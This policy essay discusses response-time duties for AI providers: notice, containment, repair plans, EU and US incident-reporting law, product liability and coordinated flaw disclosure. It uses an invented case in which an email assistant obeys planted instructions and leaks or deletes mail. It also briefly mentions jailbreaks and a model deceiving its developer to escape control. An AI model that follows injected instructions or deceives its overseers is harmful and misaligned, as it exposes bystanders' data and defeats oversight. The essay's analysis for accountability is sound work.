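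A provider can promise a date for the repair plan without knowing how the repair will go, because the plan is only a document. It should give what is known about the cause, the part of the system engineers will change, the test the change must pass and the date of the next report. OpenAI took seven days to publish its account of the GPT-4o update. Anthropic published its accounts of the Claude Code faults up to 50 days after a fault began, but it spent much of that time finding the cause. If the cause is still unknown, the deployer can at least learn that from the plan and expect a long wait.

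Verification is quick at Level 1 because the feature stays off until the repair passes, and customers who rely on it have to go without it each extra day. Five days is enough for an independent tester to write variations that the provider has not seen. A hiring model needs more time because the tester has to assemble thousands of comparable applications.

Providers should owe customers money only for late notice or containment at Level 1 and late notice at Level 2, because these duties leave dated records. If providers also had to pay for late repair plans, they would send vague ones on time. Missing the deadlines for the other duties could instead count towards the customer's right to terminate the contract.

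The invented mailbox leak of March 2027 shows how strict the schedule is. The report arrived at 16:00 on a Thursday, and the engineer answered 14 hours late. Triage should have ended at 16:00 on Friday, which made notice and containment due at 16:00 on Saturday. Notice came 45 hours late and containment 49 hours late. If the written review of March 22 counts as the repair plan, it was about ten days late. The provider met only the verification deadline, as the tester finished four days after the changed model went into service.

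The provider's engineers in that case found the flaw and blocked outgoing mail within one working day, but they didn't start until Monday. A smaller provider may have nobody to call in on a Saturday, and covering one post around the clock takes five employees, which could be half its staff. It could instead give each deployer a switch that turns off outgoing mail. The provider would still owe a prompt warning, but a deployer that found the leak itself could stop it at once, without waiting for the provider to read the report.

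## Should providers owe bounded times to the public?

When an AI assistant leaks emails from a mailbox, a deployer that can turn the assistant off can stop the leak without waiting for the provider. The people whose emails are in the mailbox can't do that, and many of them don't know that an assistant reads their mail. A time limit that protects them has to come from outside the deployer's contract with the provider.

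### People outside the contract

A contract ordinarily gives rights only to the parties that made it, though there are exceptions. In England, for example, an outsider has been able to enforce a contract term since 1999 if the contract says so. But commercial contracts usually rule this out, and a deployer has little reason to object, since it would be paying its provider for a promise that benefits outsiders.

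In the 11 days before X first restricted Grok's photo-editing feature in January 2026, users made an estimated three million sexualised images. People in those images who had never joined X had no agreement with xAI, so they could not hold it to a deadline. Having an account didn't help the writer Ashley St. Clair much. She sued xAI in New York that month, alleging that Grok kept making such images of her after she had asked it to stop. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service obliged her to bring the dispute there.

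Other consumers are in much the same position. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms for the United States capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. A 10% service credit would add only $2 for a $20 monthly subscription and nothing for a free account. Few people will hire a lawyer over sums like these, and no consumer can negotiate better terms.

### What the law requires now

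The EU's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on providers of high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include tools that sort job applications, mark exams or decide who can get a loan. A provider with reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell deployers. It must also report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

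Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of days for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time to report | Time to repair |
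|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Immediately", with no number |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No number |
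| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None, but progress reports at least every four weeks |
| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | In force since December 2, 2026 | None | Must correct reported misuse, with no number |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
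| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | None | None, but a missing safety update can make the manufacturer liable |

Every deadline in the table given in days or hours is for reporting to authorities, and the public may never see those reports. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

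The EU postponed its high-risk duties in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The reporting deadlines for high-risk systems are in a part of the AI Act that takes effect earlier. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect before then. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and enforcement started on August 2 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

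The postponement also exempts older systems. A hiring model on sale before December 2, 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A model used by a public authority must comply by August 2030. The exemption could discourage thorough repairs. If retraining a biased model counts as a significant change, it triggers all the high-risk duties, and the provider may avoid them by adding a filter instead of retraining.

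The ban on sexual images made without consent comes closest to a repair duty that protects bystanders. Under the amended Act, a provider breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. The amending regulation says that corrective measures should be reasonable for the system and the way it was released, so the developer of a downloadable model would have to do less than X.

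The AI Office can also set a specific deadline. It supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. When it finds a breach, it can order the company to comply within a "reasonable period" that it specifies, then charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. Unlike service credits, these charges have no monthly cap.

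This deadline comes late, however, because the Office must first send the company its preliminary findings. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. At its early January rate, Grok would have made about 32 million more images in that time.

The American state laws cover much rarer events. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted incident reporting for the most powerful models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control. Neither the mailbox leak nor the Grok images would have to be reported.

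Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, including one made by AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, whether or not that person is a customer. But the duty applies to each image and not to the model that made it, so a victim may have to send a new request for every new picture.

### Liability for a missing update

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Bystanders as well as buyers can claim compensation, and a contract can't remove that right.

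Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from the lack of an update that was needed to keep the product safe and was within its control. A hosted provider controls its model for as long as it offers it, so it cannot use the defence for a safety flaw it left unrepaired, however safe the model seemed at release. The Directive sets no deadline for repairs, but it makes providers liable for injuries that a timely update would have prevented.

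The Directive covers a limited range of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The Directive also covers damage to private property and the destruction of personal data, but a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination does not count by itself. If the email assistant followed a planted instruction to delete a family's photographs, the family could claim for them. If it sent the photographs to a stranger, they would have to rely on data protection law, which allows compensation for leaks but requires people to be told of a dangerous leak only "without undue delay". A job applicant rejected because of discrimination would have to rely on discrimination law.

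The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament is split on the issue.

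### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a law that would give bystanders a general claim against AI developers, but members of both parties have proposed several.

| Proposal | Stage | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties; power to block or halt dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
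| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent evaluation; power to block dangerous models |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | An easier route for third parties to sue developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill, from September 2025 | Product liability for AI systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, from July 2026 | A duty to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems |

As their sponsors and reporters describe them, none of these bills sets a number of days for repairing a flaw. The SAFE AI Act would do the most for bystanders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) first outlined it in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of the three main bills but criticizes the 18-month wait before most of its measures start. Emergency orders to halt a model would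 be available almost at once.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a duty to have a containment tool. Under that duty, a provider could no longer excuse a delay by saying it had no way to stop the system. But xAI's 11-day delay over Grok's images was not caused by the lack of a switch, so the duty also needs a deadline for using the tool.

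The CLAIM Act concerns harm caused by a developer's AI agents, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Senator Mark Warner cited the incident when he introduced a package of AI bills the same day, but its reporting system would be voluntary.

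Other proposals would stop companies from using contracts to shift the loss. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a Senate proposal that covers financial loss, reputational injury and psychological anguish, so it would apply to both the mailbox leak and the Grok images. The proposal would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses.

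A federal law could also weaken existing duties. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, possibly including the reporting deadlines in California and New York. The three main bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The argument for a public duty

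The case for giving the public bounded response times rests on four claims:

1. Some flaws mainly harm people who have no contract with the provider.
2. The companies that negotiate response times have too little reason to count that harm.
3. A fixed time is easier to enforce than a duty to act "without undue delay".
4. A regulator, a court or a researcher who can publish is able to enforce it.

When a model gets a meeting date wrong, the error mostly harms the person who relied on it, and that person or their employer can complain or switch products. Outsiders bear much more of the harm from a leaked mailbox or a biased hiring model, and nearly all of it when a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. A public duty should therefore cover only flaws that can seriously harm people outside the contract, and leave errors like wrong dates to the contract.

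The invented email figures show how a bargain between two sensible companies can leave outsiders exposed. Switching off outgoing mail prevented $1,900 of harm an hour and cost customers $300 an hour in lost use. If only 15 percent of the harm falls on customers, switching off the mail saves them $285 an hour, less than the $300 it costs them, so both companies would do better by leaving it on. Outsiders would then lose $1,615 an hour that switching it off could have prevented.

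Companies reply that they do count harm to outsiders, because bad publicity and lawsuits cost them money. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues for liability on similar grounds, that it gives companies a reason to look for dangers before release. Publicity certainly has some effect, but the effect may depend on who is embarrassed. xAI silenced Grok within 16 hours when the chatbot praised Hitler under the company's own name, but took 11 days to restrict a feature that humiliated strangers. Two incidents at one company are weak evidence of a general pattern, but the difference is consistent with companies acting faster when they are the ones embarrassed.

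### A number or a standard

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write than loose standards but less to apply. So they are worth writing for situations that come up often and look alike. Notices and shutdowns fit this description. Whatever the flaw, the provider has to send a message or turn something off, and an official can check when it did. Repairs to trained models differ too much for one deadline to suit them all.

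American car safety law already combines the two approaches. A manufacturer must tell the regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, and generally has 60 days after that to notify owners, even if no remedy is ready. The repair has to happen within a "reasonable" time. If a dealer has had the car for 60 days without repairing it adequately, the law presumes that the time was unreasonable unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

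A rebuttable presumption would suit model repairs better than either an absolute deadline or a requirement to act "without undue delay". For instance, a law could presume that leaving a severe flaw unrepaired for 90 days is too long, unless the provider shows its test results, what it tried and that it kept containment in place throughout. The provider already has this information, while a regulator trying to prove "undue delay" would have to obtain it. A provider that made a serious attempt and failed would have a defence.

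### Who could check

Opponents can object that regulators cannot tell whether a company has repaired a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that a proposed US system of pre-release checks would bind only "in proportion to" the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Europe has the same problem, and the July regulation asks the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and permanent technical staff.

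The objection is strong against a duty to repair but much weaker against a duty to contain, since a regulator could use a dummy mailbox just as a deployer can. The AI Office can also order access to a system and appoint outside experts to help. American regulators may soon be able to get help from auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. An auditor who already has access to a company's logs could confirm the times of notices and shutdowns at little extra cost.

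Courts can enforce obligations without inspectors, but they are slow and depend on someone suing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which an American court let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the chatbot was defective. A fixed response time would simplify such cases, because a plaintiff who could show that the provider knew of a flaw on Monday and missed a legal deadline to contain it by Tuesday would have less to prove about how careful engineers should be.

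### Small developers and downloadable models

A developer with ten employees can't staff a night shift, and the developer of an open-weight model can't reach the copies other people run. Lawmakers have handled the staffing problem with size limits. California's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a limit protects small companies but leaves the people their products harm with less protection. A small company could instead owe the same notice but be allowed to switch off a dangerous feature automatically when a credible report arrives, then investigate in the morning.

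For open-weight models, a public duty could fall on whoever runs the model, as a contractual duty would. The developer could then owe only a warning and replacement files. The EU's product rules similarly exclude free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill is stricter. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. But people are known to strip the safeguards from downloadable models, so a court could find the alteration foreseeable and hold the developer liable for copies it cannot correct. That might be deliberate, to discourage the release of dangerous models, but it does not work as a response-time duty because the developer could not meet it however quickly it responded.

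### Lawful speech

Short deadlines can push a company to remove too much. In 2020, France passed a law that gave platforms 24 hours to take down plainly illegal posts, and one hour for terrorist content and child abuse images when officials demanded it. The Constitutional Council struck down these deadlines before they took effect, partly because short deadlines and heavy fines together would encourage platforms to delete lawful posts. Critics of the Take It Down Act raise the same concern about its 48-hour deadline.

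Like a platform, a model provider facing a short deadline would be tempted to block too much, and its filter would affect everyone who asks about the subject. Suppose users report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug, and the provider has 24 hours to stop it. The easiest fix is to refuse all questions about the drug, including those from patients who take it. This overblocking could be harder to notice than it is on a platform, because nobody would see a deleted post or receive a removal notice.

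The danger of suppressing lawful speech is smallest when containment stops an action. Switching off an assistant's outgoing mail suppresses nobody's opinion, and neither does stopping a tool from undressing people in photographs. A public deadline could apply automatically to flaws like these. For flaws in what a model says, the clock could start when an authority issues an order, so that someone other than the complainant and the provider has already judged whether the content is unlawful. The EU's rule on terrorist content works this way, giving platforms one hour from a removal order. Help with mass-casualty weapons is a sensible exception to waiting for an order, since the public loses little if a filter is too broad for a few weeks, although some chemists and biologists will lose more.

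### Publishing the flaw

No new law is needed for a researcher to report a model's flaw and announce a date for making it public, as researchers do with ordinary software. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected party, including developers, hosting companies, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the disclosure period and handle requests to extend it, but Longpre and Appel don't specify how long the period should be. Cattell and colleagues would add their panel for disputes and an automated way to reproduce reported flaws.

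Researchers also need protection before their deadlines can have much effect. Providers' terms often forbid reverse engineering and automated data collection, so a researcher could lose an account or face a lawsuit for testing a model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for legal safe harbours, meaning promises not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules.

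Publication is less reliable for statistical flaws than for software flaws. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the models Facebook used to detect hate speech and harassment. An outsider could damage trust in a system that works by publishing a report built from a few of the mistakes that any such model makes. Facebook could also reject a valid report by citing overall figures that outsiders cannot check. A deadline would not settle either dispute, so the panel would have to rule on the evidence before the publication date.

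Publication helps only if the people at risk can act on it. An office worker who learns that an assistant leaks mail can turn it off, but the worker's correspondents can do little except ask the worker to do so. If a published jailbreak helps people make a nerve agent, the potential victims can do nothing with it, and it would be useful mainly to attackers. For such flaws, a researcher can still threaten to publish that the flaw exists, how often it works and how long the provider has known, while keeping the prompt secret. Publishing those facts embarrasses the provider and gives regulators a reason to act, but it also gives attackers a hint, which may be enough for someone with a capable model to work out the prompt.

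### The 30-day question

Google's Project Zero set 90-day limits on other companies' repairs, and from January Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days for serious flaws. Critics can fairly ask why the same companies accept no such limit for their own models. If the companies believe a publication date makes others repair faster, it would presumably have some effect on them too.

Providers can reply that a flaw in a trained model may have no complete fix. They can also reply that when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, publishing it as soon as the first company is ready exposes the others.

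On June 1, 2017, Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre, a family of flaws in how processors guess which instructions will come next. Spectre affected chips from all three companies, and no software update could remove it entirely. The companies and researchers agreed to publish on January 9, 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days. Reporters and outside researchers worked out some of the details before then, and publication came six days early, with partial protections ready for many systems. A flaw can therefore have a publication date even when it affects a whole industry and can't be fully repaired.

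A longer period for shared flaws increases the risk of a leak, because every company that knows about the flaw might reveal it. If each company independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking it before the agreed date, the chance that none does is 82 percent with ten companies and 36 percent with 50. A center that sends a report to every affected deployer should expect a leak and prepare the shutdown instructions in advance.

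Anthropic's policy allows negotiated timelines for flaws that vendors can't repair quickly. A model provider could accept the same arrangement, starting at 30 days, with an outside coordinator deciding on extensions. An extension would delay only the publication of attack details. On day 30 the coordinator would still publish the feature at risk, the versions affected, the latest measured failure rate and whether containment was on. If the email assistant still obeyed strangers one time in six, an office worker would know that when deciding whether to trust it with the mail.
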